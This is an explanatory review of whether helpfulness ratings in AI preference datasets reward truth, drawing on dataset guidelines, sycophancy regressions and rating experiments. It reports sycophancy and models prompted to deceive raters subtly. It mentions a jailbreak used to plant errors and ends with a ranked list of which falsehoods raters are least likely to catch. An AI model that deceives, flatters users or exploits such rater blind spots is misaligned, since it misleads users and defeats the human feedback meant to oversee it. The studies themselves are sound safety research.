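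For tasks that need internet access, the HelpSteer2 guidelines also instruct raters to score a response higher if it declines to answer for lack of access than if it makes up facts. Anthropic's flight example put the replies in the same order. The rule doesn't specify which rating scale it applies to, so a rater could reasonably apply it to helpfulness.

NVIDIA's next dataset made correctness part of the definition of helpfulness. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines helpfulness as an overall rating that takes account of all the other scales, and a response earns the top score only if it acts on the request accurately. Raters could check facts with a search engine but not with AI tools. Raters also compared the two responses directly, and the guidelines reserve the strongest preference for cases such as an entirely correct answer against one with a major mistake.

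The guidelines also explain how to weigh errors. Suppose a user asks who won the European football championship in 2024. One response names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gives the correct date and city but names England. Raters should prefer the first, even though it has more errors, because the user asked who won. How much these labels reward a true claim therefore depends on how much the claim matters to the request.

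Raters skipped requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and questions about the assistant itself. The labels therefore provide little evidence about truthfulness in areas where a false answer could do the most harm, or about whether an assistant should admit to being an AI.

### Volunteers, voters and an AI judge

The volunteers who built the OpenAssistant dataset had stricter guidelines on truth, which *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reprints. They scored the "quality" of a reply instead of its helpfulness, but the project told them to put factual accuracy and helpfulness "first and foremost". It asked them to research whether a reply was accurate, and to rank correct replies above admissions of not knowing, and both above incorrect replies.

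Under the OpenAssistant guidelines, volunteers were supposed to skip rating a reply if they couldn't tell whether it was accurate. An Anthropic rater in the same position still had to pick a reply to continue the conversation, and might have picked the one that sounded more confident or gave more detail. The OpenAssistant rule keeps some of these guesses out of the data, but only when raters realise that they don't know. A volunteer who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia has no reason to skip a reply about it.

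UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4 rather than human raters, as Wang and colleagues note in their review of earlier datasets for HelpSteer3. *Helpful or Safe?* explains that the original data has separate scores for each answer's helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, so a developer could use only the helpfulness scores. But a widely used version combines all four into a single judgment of which answer is better, so anyone who trains on that version is also training on the truthfulness scores.

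Truthfulness might also influence the separate scores, since GPT-4 produced all of them. GPT-4 also has gaps in its knowledge, and it is unlikely to mark down an answer for repeating a false claim that it learned as fact.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) collected separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness on the same pairs of answers, using more than 28 human raters and AI assistance. An answer that explains how to commit a crime could therefore win on helpfulness and lose on harmlessness. The split doesn't remove truth from either label, so a rater who notices a false claim still has to count it under one of them or ignore it.

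Stanford Human Preferences draws on Reddit, where readers vote comments up or down without a research team telling them what to count as helpful. By contrast, Bai and colleagues place OpenAI's WebGPT project among work on truthfulness because it combined human feedback with internet searches, so comparisons of its answers are unlikely to measure helpfulness apart from truthfulness.

LaMDA, a Google dialogue model from 2022, is harder to classify because Bai and colleagues' description of it doesn't establish whether an answer had to be correct to count as helpful. They say its developers wanted dialogue that was both helpful and factually grounded, and that its raters scored answers one at a time. HelpSteer and HelpSteer3 both have a separate scale for correctness, but only HelpSteer3 also includes correctness in its definition of helpfulness.

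The table compares the datasets. A dash marks a point that the descriptions above leave open.

| Dataset | Who gave the labels | Does the definition of helpfulness include truth? | Separate label for truth? | Could raters look things up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness half | Workers on Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Yes, raters chose the more "helpful and honest" reply | No | Yes, Anthropic asked them to check specific claims |
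| HelpSteer | About 200 US contractors | No | Yes, correctness (mixed with completeness) | Guidelines don't mention it |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 US contractors | No, but another rule puts declining above making up facts | Yes, correctness (mixed with completeness) | Not stated, though raters could mark claims they couldn't verify |
| HelpSteer3 | More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions | Yes | Yes, correctness (mixed with completeness) | Yes, with search engines but not AI tools |
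| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Yes, as part of "quality" | No | Yes, the guidelines asked for research |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | More than 28 people, with AI assistance | – | No, the other label is harmlessness | – |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users | No definition | No | Yes, but nobody asked them to |
| WebGPT comparisons | Human raters | – | – | – |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | – | Yes, truthfulness and honesty, but one version merges them with helpfulness | – |

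### Which datasets left truth out

Of the datasets whose definitions are clear, only HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 define helpfulness for raters without mentioning truth. HelpSteer is the better example of this because it lacks HelpSteer2's rule about made-up facts. Voters in Stanford Human Preferences had no definition at all, but they were free to reward truth as much as they liked.

None of the guidelines for HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant and the three HelpSteer datasets tells raters to ignore truth, even where truth isn't mentioned. A HelpSteer rater who knows that Canberra is Australia's capital would still give the answer "Sydney" a lower helpfulness score, and deleting the correctness scores before training would not change that lower score.

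## Statistical studies of what helpfulness labels reward

The instructions given to raters are a poor guide to how much they reward truth. Anthropic asked its raters to check claims, yet they often preferred replies with dead links. NVIDIA did not mention facts in its first definition of helpfulness, but its contractors may have given false answers lower scores anyway. Several research groups have therefore looked for patterns in the labels themselves.

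### Separating truth from length and tone

Answers in a real dataset rarely differ only in truth, as the Canberra and Sydney answers do. The true one may also be longer or friendlier, and either could explain why it won. With thousands of comparisons, researchers can estimate how much each feature contributes. For each pair, they record whether answer A has more of a feature (+1), answer B has more (−1) or the two are equal (0). They then fit

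P(A preferred to B) = s(w1 × f1 + w2 × f2 + ...)

where each f is a recorded difference and each w is the weight that best explains the raters' choices. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the gap between two scores written as a weighted sum of features. The w for truth is the truth weight, in points of score. If two answers differ only in truth, every other f is zero and the true answer wins with probability s(w).

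An invented example shows how this works with two features. Suppose the longer answer wins 65% of the time when it is also the true one, and 55% of the time when it is the false one. The logarithms of the odds are 0.62 and 0.20. Length and truth favour the same answer in the first case and opposite answers in the second, so

w(length) + w(truth) = 0.62
w(length) − w(truth) = 0.20

which gives 0.41 for length and 0.21 for truth. A true answer would beat a false one of the same length about 55% of the time. Someone who looked only at the first group would see true answers winning 65% of the time and credit truth with an advantage that belongs mostly to length.

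A regression does the same for many features at once. It works only if the features vary separately across enough pairs of answers, and if somebody can tell which answer is true.

### Truth and agreement in Anthropic's labels

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, applied this design to 15,000 random pairs from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. They used Claude 2 to suggest features, then asked GPT-4 to compare the two replies in each pair on every feature. GPT-4 judged which reply was more truthful, meaning "objectively correct", or whether the two were about equal. Other features included empathy, humour, relevance and agreement with the user's beliefs.

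With the other features held fixed, replies were more likely to win if they were truthful or if they matched the user's beliefs. No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so a reply that differed from its rival only in being more truthful would win between 50% and about 56% of the time. A more exact figure isn't available because the researchers plotted the estimates with their 95% intervals but didn't print the values. Their chart lists truthfulness fifth of 23 features, after matching the user's beliefs and being authoritative, empathetic and relevant.

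An effect this small can still matter because training magnifies it. A 56% share corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. With a penalty strength of 0.2, that gap would make the optimal model's odds of a true answer 3.3 times those of the starting model. A 53% share would make them 1.8 times as high.

Together, the features predicted raters' choices 71.3% of the time on held-out pairs. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter preference model, trained on the same data, reached about 72%. The features therefore seem to cover most of what a preference model can learn from these labels, although similar accuracy doesn't prove that the model relies on the same features.

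The true effects may be slightly larger than the estimates because Sharma and colleagues used a statistical prior that pulls every weight towards zero. They chose the strength that best predicted held-out choices. In a simplified case with one feature and 10,000 pairs that differ on it, this prior would lower the weight by about 0.04, which reduces the chance of winning by about one percentage point. That is noticeable, since the largest effect is about six points.

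Agreement with the user also ranked first partly because the researchers combined two effects. They asked GPT-4 separately about beliefs the user stated and beliefs the user implied, but the two effects were hard to tell apart, so they reported them as one. Truthfulness had only one question. If the two kinds of agreement contributed equally, each would have about half the combined effect, and truthfulness might outrank each of them.

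The ranking of features stayed fairly stable when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or one feature at a time. Agreement was always among the most predictive features, though authority sometimes overtook it. GPT-4 defined an authoritative reply as one written in a confident or forceful way that might not express nuance. Rewarding that style can make a model less truthful if its false answers are more confident than its true ones.

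These results don't show that raters preferred agreement to truth, because the regression gives agreement a single weight whether the user was right or wrong. When a user correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, for example, a reply that agrees is also truthful.

### When the user is right and when the user is wrong

The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, identified the claims users made and labeled them as valid, invalid (refuted by the evidence), contested and so on. It also placed each response on a seven-step scale of agreeableness, from a strong challenge to an explicit endorsement.

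In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of 18,060 pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. The researchers' measure is the difference, +10.6 points, which they also calculated for two other datasets. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask two models a question and vote for the answer they prefer. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries choose among four responses. Neither dataset strictly consists of helpfulness labels, because participants were not asked which answer was more helpful.

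Much of the variation between datasets comes from ties. With ties left out, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
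| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Valid, from a user open to criticism | +13.9 | +13.4 | +3.2 |
| Invalid, from a user open to criticism | +6.7 | −3.5 | +4.1 |

For valid factual claims in HH-RLHF, the raters were mostly favouring responses that agreed with something true, so the gap of +14.5 is not a sign of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter people.

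Invalid factual claims are the clearest test, because agreeing with the user then means endorsing a falsehood. Raters who reward truth should therefore tend to prefer the less agreeable response. The paper has no table of this case for HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena. Its only figure is for the American annotators in Community Alignment, whose gap was +10.1 for invalid factual claims and +3.4 for valid ones.

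These annotators seem to have preferred agreement to the same modest degree whether or not the user was right, which would mean that truth had little effect on these choices. Among pairs that weren't tied, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time when the user's claim was valid and 60% when it was invalid. The preference for agreement looks stronger for invalid claims when ties are included, mostly because only about half of those pairs were tied, compared with four in five for valid claims. The evidence is thin, because the invalid claims supplied only 375 pairs, from about 125 four-way choices. Even if all the pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way.

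For HH-RLHF, the closest available comparison is between valid and invalid claims from users who seemed open to criticism. As in the invented example, agreeing with the user is truthful when the claim is valid and untruthful when it is invalid, so half the sum of the two gaps estimates the appeal of agreement, and half the difference estimates the appeal of truth. This gives about 10 points for agreement and 4 for truth in HH-RLHF, about 5 for agreement and 8 for truth in Chatbot Arena, and about 4 for agreement and nothing for truth in Community Alignment.

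These are rough estimates, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't make them. The categories mix factual claims with moral and personal ones, and conversations that contain a false claim may differ in other ways from those that don't. A category needed only slightly more than 100 comparisons to appear in the paper, and with exactly 100, half of them ties, a gap would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

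A second check compares two kinds of mistake, accepting a claim that should have been corrected and strongly challenging a valid one. In HH-RLHF, when only one of the two responses wrongly accepted a claim, raters picked that response 58% of the time. When only one wrongly challenged a claim, they rejected it 59% of the time. The two figures would be almost the same if raters liked agreement and gave truth practically no weight. In Chatbot Arena, voters picked the response that wrongly accepted a claim 55% of the time but rejected the one that wrongly challenged a claim 74% of the time, so they may have given truth more weight.

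In both comparisons, the truth weight was higher in Chatbot Arena than in HH-RLHF, even though only HH-RLHF came with instructions about honesty. One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena usually compares different models, while both responses in HH-RLHF often came from the same model. In Chatbot Arena, the weaker model may make more factual errors and also write worse answers in general, in which case voters would reject false answers partly for other faults.

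The gap also varied with the user's attitude. When users made valid claims but seemed defensive or eager for approval, it rose to +19.3 in HH-RLHF and +21.8 in Chatbot Arena, and it was nearly as large when such users made contested claims. In both datasets, the person who wrote the message usually also judged the answers, so a defensive user was probably a defensive rater too. This may explain the gap of +23.4 for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where people often voted on answers about their own behaviour.

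The gap was smaller for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in HH-RLHF (+2.9 versus +12.5) but larger in Chatbot Arena (+16.3 versus +7.8). Anthropic's raters may have taken more care when a mistake could hurt someone, but the pattern could also come from differences in the topics people raised in each setting.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most user claims in a dataset are valid, a model may learn a general link between agreement and reward. It would then agree with false claims too, even if raters had favoured agreement only because the users were right.

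### Correctness scores and written reasons

NVIDIA's contractors scored helpfulness and correctness separately, so researchers can measure how closely the two are related without an AI judge. NVIDIA's researchers report a correlation of about 0.85 between the two scores in HelpSteer and about 0.94 in HelpSteer2. A correlation of 1 would mean that either score could be calculated exactly from the other. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation the scores have in common, 72% for HelpSteer and 88% for HelpSteer2.

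The obvious explanation for the correlation is that an answer's helpfulness depends largely on its truth, so a contractor who lowers the correctness score for a false claim has good reason to lower the helpfulness score too. If this accounts for most of the correlation, helpfulness scores strongly reward truth, even though their definition doesn't mention it.

But a contractor might also form a single overall impression of an answer and let it influence both scores, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites research on such effects going back to 1920. A contractor impressed by a long, well-organised answer might give it 4 for both helpfulness and correctness without checking any of its claims, so the scores would match whether or not the answer was true.

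The definitions make a high correlation likely, because an incomplete response loses points on both scales. Hard requests probably raise the correlation further, because models tend to score badly on both scales when they struggle with a task. Preference training depends on differences between answers to the same prompt, and a correlation across all responses can be high even if the answer that scores better on one scale often scores worse on the other.

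The rise from 0.85 to 0.94 could have occurred even if the later raters cared no more about facts than the earlier ones. Several people scored each response in HelpSteer2, and combining their scores cancels out individual errors, which strengthens almost any correlation. Combining scores doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share, such as favoring a confident tone.

Researchers could test for a halo effect by having one group score correctness and another score helpfulness. If the correlation between the two scores fell sharply, much of it would have come from individual raters' impressions. A better test would be to change only one fact in a response. Raters who missed the change would give the same scores as before.

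HelpSteer2's raters also explained in writing why they preferred one response to another. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, used these explanations to derive principles for AI systems. In one example, a user complains of having "a flurk in my glooben", which is nonsense. One response asks the user to rephrase the concern in English, while a longer one asks what the two strange words mean. The rater preferred the longer response, explaining that the other was a little snarky and that its request for English seemed dismissive. Without that explanation, someone could easily assume that the rater preferred the longer response for its detail.

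Bell and colleagues then counted how many explanations contained at least one keyword for each of six themes. Keywords for factual accuracy appeared in 25.1% of explanations, those for directness in 14.2%, and those for tone in 3.6%. Safety, ethics and fairness each appeared in less than 3%. The themes came from a separate survey in which people explained their choice between two sets of principles for AI, so the list omits qualities that raters often judge, such as length and completeness.

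A quarter is a sizeable share, but it doesn't measure how much weight raters gave to truthfulness. The count would include an explanation that calls both responses accurate and then prefers the friendlier one, and it might miss one that says the treaty was signed in 1648, not 1658. The figure also seems low beside a correlation of 0.94. Both responses may often have been factually sound, so raters had to choose between them on other grounds. Alternatively, raters' correctness scores may often have reflected completeness or a general impression.

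### What people say they value

People mention facts more often when they describe what they want from AI in general. Bell and colleagues found keywords for factual accuracy in 33.1% of the statements that participants wrote for PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first used sliders to show how important various qualities were to them, then talked to AI models and rated the answers from 1 to 100. Researchers can therefore compare what people said they valued with what they rewarded.

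Chen and colleagues studied 1,396 participants and 29,347 responses from 21 models. Using sliders, participants rated the importance of producing "factual and informative" responses at 88.7 out of 100 on average. Only helpfulness scored higher, at 89.6. Creativity averaged 69.8, and reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54.2.

For each conversation, up to four models answered the same opening prompt. Chen and colleagues compared only these answers, so differences between prompts or between generous and strict participants couldn't affect the results. They measured twelve features of each response. Seven were meant to stand in for the qualities on the sliders, and the other five, such as length and formatting, were features the survey hadn't asked about.

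Length had the strongest link to ratings. Answers one standard deviation longer, measured among answers to the same prompt, were rated 5.6 points higher out of 100. Ratings were 1.9 points higher with lists and headings and 2.1 points lower with refusal phrases or reminders that the speaker was an AI. Relevance to the prompt, the stand-in for helpfulness, went with 3.7 more points, and cautious phrases made almost no difference. Together, the five features that the survey left out explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven stand-ins.

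The study measures factuality by counting numbers and capitalised words, so it can't show that people say they want facts and then reward length. The Canberra and Sydney answers would get the same score, because each names one city and gives the year 1927. A response full of invented dates would score higher than a correct explanation with no dates. After a conversation, participants rated how factual and informative their chosen response had been. These ratings had almost no link to the density of numbers and names (0.01 on a standardised scale) and a stronger, though still weak, link to length (0.09).

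That last result supports the halo explanation for the HelpSteer scores, since people tended to perceive longer answers as more factual. They may have been partly right, because the median response in PRISM was only 57 words, so a longer one often had room for more information.

Some of the apparent effect of length may come from other qualities that longer responses tend to have. When participants compared two responses from the same model later in each conversation, the estimated effect of length dropped from 5.6 points to 1.8. The first-round formula had already adjusted for each model's average rating, but responses from different models can still differ in ways that the twelve features don't capture. Comparing responses from the same model removes many of these differences.

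With the text measures, the average connection between participants' stated priorities and their ratings was almost exactly zero. But when Chen and colleagues replaced those measures with other participants' impressions of each model, people who gave a quality higher priority tended to prefer models that others had perceived as strong on it. This result averages over seven qualities, so it doesn't show how well the pattern holds for factuality. It also concerns how factual a model seemed to people, who could all have been wrong in the same way.

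The penalty for refusals and AI disclaimers is more relevant to honesty than to truth. Anthropic told its raters to prefer an honest admission to an invented answer, while PRISM's participants gave lower ratings to responses with refusals or disclaimers. But counting phrases can't separate honest admissions from needless refusals to help.

### When nobody knows which answer was true

All of these studies rely on someone's judgement of what is true, or on a substitute for it. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4, which was given the conversation and the two replies but no list of correct answers. They checked some of its comparisons by hand and got similar results with Claude 2, but two language models can easily share a mistake.

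Random mistakes by the judge make truth look less important to raters than it is. Suppose raters prefer the true answer 55% of the time, and the judge identifies it correctly in 80% of pairs. The answers that the judge calls true would then win 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45%, or 53% of the time, so the measured advantage over 50% would be 3 percentage points instead of 5.

Mistakes that the judge shares with the raters have the opposite effect. If a rater believes a popular myth and GPT-4 marks an answer repeating it as truthful, the rater picks that false answer and the regression counts the choice as a reward for truth. The estimate then measures how much raters reward answers that GPT-4 marks as truthful. It covers obvious errors well but misses those where a preference model would most need correcting.

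The AI judges in the Meta study also often disagreed with each other. The main judge matched a human majority on 92% of 299 test items. But on pairs from the preference datasets, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that any two of three AI judges agreed only 54–61% of the time on which response was more agreeable, or whether they were tied. One judge flagged 42% of responses for wrongly agreeing with the user, and another flagged 31%. All three found a positive overall gap in every dataset, so that result is fairly secure. The figures for narrow categories, such as invalid moral claims, depend much more on the choice of judge.

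Other features can also distort the truth weight. GPT-4 answered questions about how concise and informative the HH-RLHF replies were, but the regression didn't include their length. If truthful replies tended to be longer and raters liked length, the truth weight may include some of the effect of length, which would inflate it. The regression did include how well supported, logically sound and informative each reply was. A false claim often makes a reply worse in all of these ways, so holding them fixed removes part of the harm that the falsehood did, which would shrink the truth weight. The data don't show which distortion is larger.

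An average over thousands of conversations can also hide opposite effects. A single weight for truthfulness could be positive even if raters rewarded falsehood on subjects where they catch few errors.

Many claims in these conversations can't be checked. A reader of the transcript can't tell whether a user's boss really shouted at them, or whether a cat will accept a new dog if they eat side by side. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing questions with known answers and preparing true and false replies, as Sharma and colleagues did in a separate experiment on common misconceptions.

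## Rating experiments: which falsehoods raters and preference models miss

Preparing the true and false answers in advance also lets researchers choose how well to hide a falsehood and see when raters stop noticing it.

### Corrections against convincing agreement

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only ten percent of their brains. About half came from either TruthfulQA, a public set of questions that many people get wrong, or a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 suggested the rest, and one of the researchers checked them.

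In each test, a user states a misconception and asks what the assistant thinks. For example, one user says that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. The false reply agrees and claims that the sun looks white in NASA's photos only because the cameras have special filters. The explained correction says that the atmosphere scatters some colours more than others, which makes the sun look yellow from the ground. The researchers also wrote bare corrections that give no reason, such as "That seems wrong to me".

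The false replies were more persuasive than an ordinary assistant's mistakes would usually be. The researchers prompted a helpful-only version of Claude 1.3 to deceive people subtly, sampled 4,096 replies for each misconception and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. The same language model wrote the explained corrections, apparently without this selection.

Five crowd workers compared each false reply with the explained correction, giving 1,330 judgements. Sharma and colleagues asked only which reply was better, and told the workers not to look anything up. The workers usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. The paper plots these results without printing the rates, but the highest mark on the chart's axis is 40%, so workers probably preferred the false reply in no more than about half the comparisons at any level of difficulty.

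The researchers ranked the claims by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true, then divided the list into eight difficulty levels. The hardest level includes the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, which some nutrition research supports, so a worker who sided with the user on that claim may not have been fooled. The researchers warn that some of the misconceptions may be true.

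The workers judged someone else's misconception, whereas raters in HH-RLHF usually judged replies to their own messages. A rater who believes the sun is yellow and has just said so may be harder to persuade than these workers were.

The preference model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness, made similar errors. It usually scored the explained correction above the false reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. It scored the false reply above a bare correction 95% of the time, even though the researchers used the highest-scoring of three bare corrections. A user told only "That seems wrong to me" learns very little, so a low helpfulness score is understandable, but the false reply scored higher with a detailed explanation that misinforms the user.

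The researchers then used the preference model to pick the best of all 4,096 replies to each misconception. Some replies corrected the user despite the instruction to deceive. For the hardest misconceptions, the preference model picked a false reply about 75% of the time. An ideal judge, which would pick a correction whenever there was one, would have picked a false reply only about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a correction was available but the preference model scored a false reply higher.

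The same preference model picked fewer false replies when the researchers added an opening exchange in which the user asks for strict factual accuracy, so missing knowledge doesn't fully explain these mistakes. The model could evidently distinguish some of these falsehoods from the truth, but its usual scores gave the difference too little weight.

### How confidence hides errors

Raters can miss errors in confident writing even when they are looking for them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different styles. They told the models to sound uncertain and unfamiliar with the topic for the cautious style, and authoritative, persuasive and very knowledgeable for the assertive style. Crowd workers, who didn't see these instructions, marked whether each response contained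 a factual error. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves to estimate the true error rate.

| Style | Responses with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

These figures leave out responses that refused the request. The last column is a rough upper limit on the share of faulty responses that crowd workers caught, since they may also have marked some correct ones. The researchers' percentages are consistent with only 6 to 14 faulty responses in each style, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, the crowd workers got the order backwards, finding the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. In the detection model from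 the theory section, catching 9% of errors would be just below the break-even rate, even for raters who lean only slightly towards the false answer.

These workers had more reason to notice errors than most helpfulness raters do. Hosking and colleagues asked them specifically about factual errors and told them to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. But the workers received £0.60 for each pair of responses and earned a median of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time, they also had to look for six other kinds of error.

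In an earlier part of the study, one group of workers marked errors in 900 responses and another group scored the same responses from 1 to 5 on whatever they considered important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of text the user had supplied lowered it much less. The regression method can't explain this difference, because it shrinks the weights of rare errors most, and refusals were rarer than factual errors. Even the small penalty for factual errors may overstate the effect of a typical one, because it is based on errors that other crowd workers noticed.

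Assertive responses also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, though good responses may simply sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses people rated about as highly. The models differed in too many other ways to show that RLHF was the cause.

Hosking and colleagues also tested for the halo effect, which might explain why correctness and helpfulness scores are so similar in the HelpSteer datasets. They paired some responses with the wrong request, for example a summary of one news article with the text of another. This made the responses irrelevant but didn't change whether their facts were true. Workers still marked these responses as factually wrong more often, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Their judgements of truth therefore partly reflected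 a general impression of the response.

Overall scores also followed the listed errors more closely among workers who had just gone through the list than among workers who never saw it. A developer who asks raters about correctness before helpfulness may therefore unintentionally increase the truth weight of the helpfulness label.

### Errors against length

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted errors of varying severity in answers to 40 general questions. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers edited them where necessary. Some answers were correct, some had one minor factual error, some had several minor errors, and some had several major ones. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Major errors included bad advice. For example, one answer about how to deal with stress recommended ten cups of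 coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

The raters were 377 crowd workers in the United States and 20 people Wu and Aji call experts, who all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They picked the better of two answers or declared a tie. In a second round, they judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Helpfulness meant how relevant and thorough the answer was and whether it addressed the question.

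The researchers published the results as Elo ratings, which convert into expected win rates. The table shows how often a correct 100-word answer would beat each rival, counting a tie as half a win.

| Rival answer | Crowd, overall | Experts, overall | Crowd, helpfulness only | Experts, helpfulness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor error | 52% | 54% | 50% | 58% |
| Several minor errors | 58% | 69% | 49% | 69% |
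| Several major errors | 59% | 83% | 51% | 75% |
| Correct, but half as long | 67% | 68% | 59% | 79% |

Crowd workers penalised brevity more than major errors. By the same conversion, they would prefer a long answer with several major errors to a short correct one 58% of the time, while experts would prefer the short correct answer 69% of the time. The experts judged only 200 overall comparisons, so each of the study's 12 kinds of answer appeared about 33 times, and small differences between the experts' ratings of them mean little.

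When crowd workers judged helpfulness alone, whether an answer was true made almost no difference to their choices. They also rated accuracy separately, and on those ratings the correct answer would beat one with several minor errors only 53% of the time. So they probably missed most of the errors, rather than noticing them and leaving them to the accuracy question.

The experts noticed more errors. Their ratings imply that the correct answer would beat one with several major errors 78% of the time on accuracy and 75% of the time on helpfulness. The penalty was nearly as large under helpfulness even though its definition didn't mention truth and the experts could already penalise errors under accuracy. This is the best evidence in these experiments that raters who notice errors still penalise them under helpfulness when its definition leaves out truth. But the sample was small, and each expert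 rated all three qualities, so a halo effect could explain some of the similarity between the accuracy and helpfulness ratings.

### True answers that don't help

Raters may also choose a falsehood because the true answer is useless to them. In an experiment in *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), 80 people each chose five times between a false response and a true but uninformative one. They chose the false response 273 times out of 400 (68%). They then had to verify particular sentences from the response they preferred, and 85% of those who had chosen the falsehood answered correctly. Many of them could apparently have caught the falsehood before choosing if asked to check.

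Anthropic's early preference models had the same weakness. In its 2022 HH-RLHF work, Anthropic tested them on pairs of answers in which one was clearly more helpful, honest or harmless. The models picked the better answer 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for people in another group's study. But in all three cases where the largest model was confidently wrong, it scored a polished but misleading answer above one that admitted ignorance.

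The worst of these cases was the pair of answers about American presidential elections. The misleading answer begins by claiming that the assistant searched Google and found the information on a government website. It then gives each state as many electors as it has members of the House of Representatives, leaving out the two for its senators. It puts the total number of electors at 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win out of 538. It also says that a candidate needs at least 250, which it describes as nearly all of the electors.

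The answer's figures are inconsistent, though the researchers called these inaccuracies subtle. The House has 435 members, so the answer's rule would give 438 electors, including three for Washington, D.C. A reader who knew the size of the House could spot the problem without looking anything up.

This example is weak evidence about ordinary answers, because the researchers wrote the answer by hand and the preference models had trained only on text from language models. In Sharma and colleagues' misconception experiment, false replies written by a language model still nearly always beat bare corrections. But people wrote those corrections, so unfamiliar text may have affected that result too.

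Anthropic's preference models also predicted raters' choices less accurately when both answers had high scores. The researchers suggested several reasons, including that good answers are harder to tell apart and that the training data contained fewer of them. Either would make it harder for a preference model to learn to reward truth from pairs of polished answers in which only one contains an error.

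### Newer tests of preference models

Researchers now test preference models on pairs of answers in which they have planted a falsehood in one answer. For open-ended chat, *RM-Bench* (2024) started from 519 prompts that involve knowledge of the world. GPT-4o wrote a good answer to each, and the researchers then used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, to make a version with factual errors. People checked that the first answer was correct and that the second contained errors. Only 183 pairs passed, about a third. The checking probably removed some errors that people had trouble confirming, so the hardest falsehoods may be missing.

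*RewardBench 2* (2025) lists factuality, mathematics and following instructions as the three areas that challenged leading preference models most. The same models scored much lower on this test than on the original RewardBench, so a good score on the older test did not mean that a model would handle harder cases well. Developers train these models on many kinds of data, so the results can't show how much of the weakness in factuality comes from helpfulness labels.

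The rating experiments by Sharma, Hosking, Wu and their colleagues used answers from models released by 2023. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so a larger share of their falsehoods are probably the kind that raters in these experiments missed. Results also depend on the raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when users made unsupported claims about themselves, annotators in Community Alignment tended to prefer the less agreeable response, by 7.7 points.

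### Which falsehoods a helpfulness label is likely to penalise

The following order ranks falsehoods from most to least likely to lose a comparison. It is partly a judgement, because the experiments don't compare every kind directly. It assumes that raters have no special instructions about truth and rarely look anything up. In each example, a tourist wants to visit the Australian parliament.

1. Plain errors, such as sending the tourist to Sydney. Any rater who knows the capital can catch this without effort, and Wu and Aji's experts strongly penalised major errors. Their crowd workers did so only mildly, so even here the penalty depends heavily on who is rating.
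2. Checkable inventions, such as a made-up web address for booking a tour. One click would expose it, but Anthropic's raters often preferred replies with dead links, so these labels may reward the invention.
3. Subtle errors, such as saying that parliament moved to Canberra in 1929 instead of 1927. Few raters know the date, and nothing about the claim invites them to check it. If the rest of the answer is confident and well written, they will probably accept it.
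4. Misleading omissions, such as describing the tours without mentioning that the building is closed that week. There is no false sentence to find, so a rater will probably notice only if the other answer mentions the closure. Wu and Aji's raters did penalise short answers, but that was for giving less detail. Leaving out one important fact need not make an answer any shorter.
5. False claims about the model itself, such as saying that the assistant has just checked the parliament's website. The rater usually can't see whether it did, and the claim makes everything else in the answer seem more reliable.

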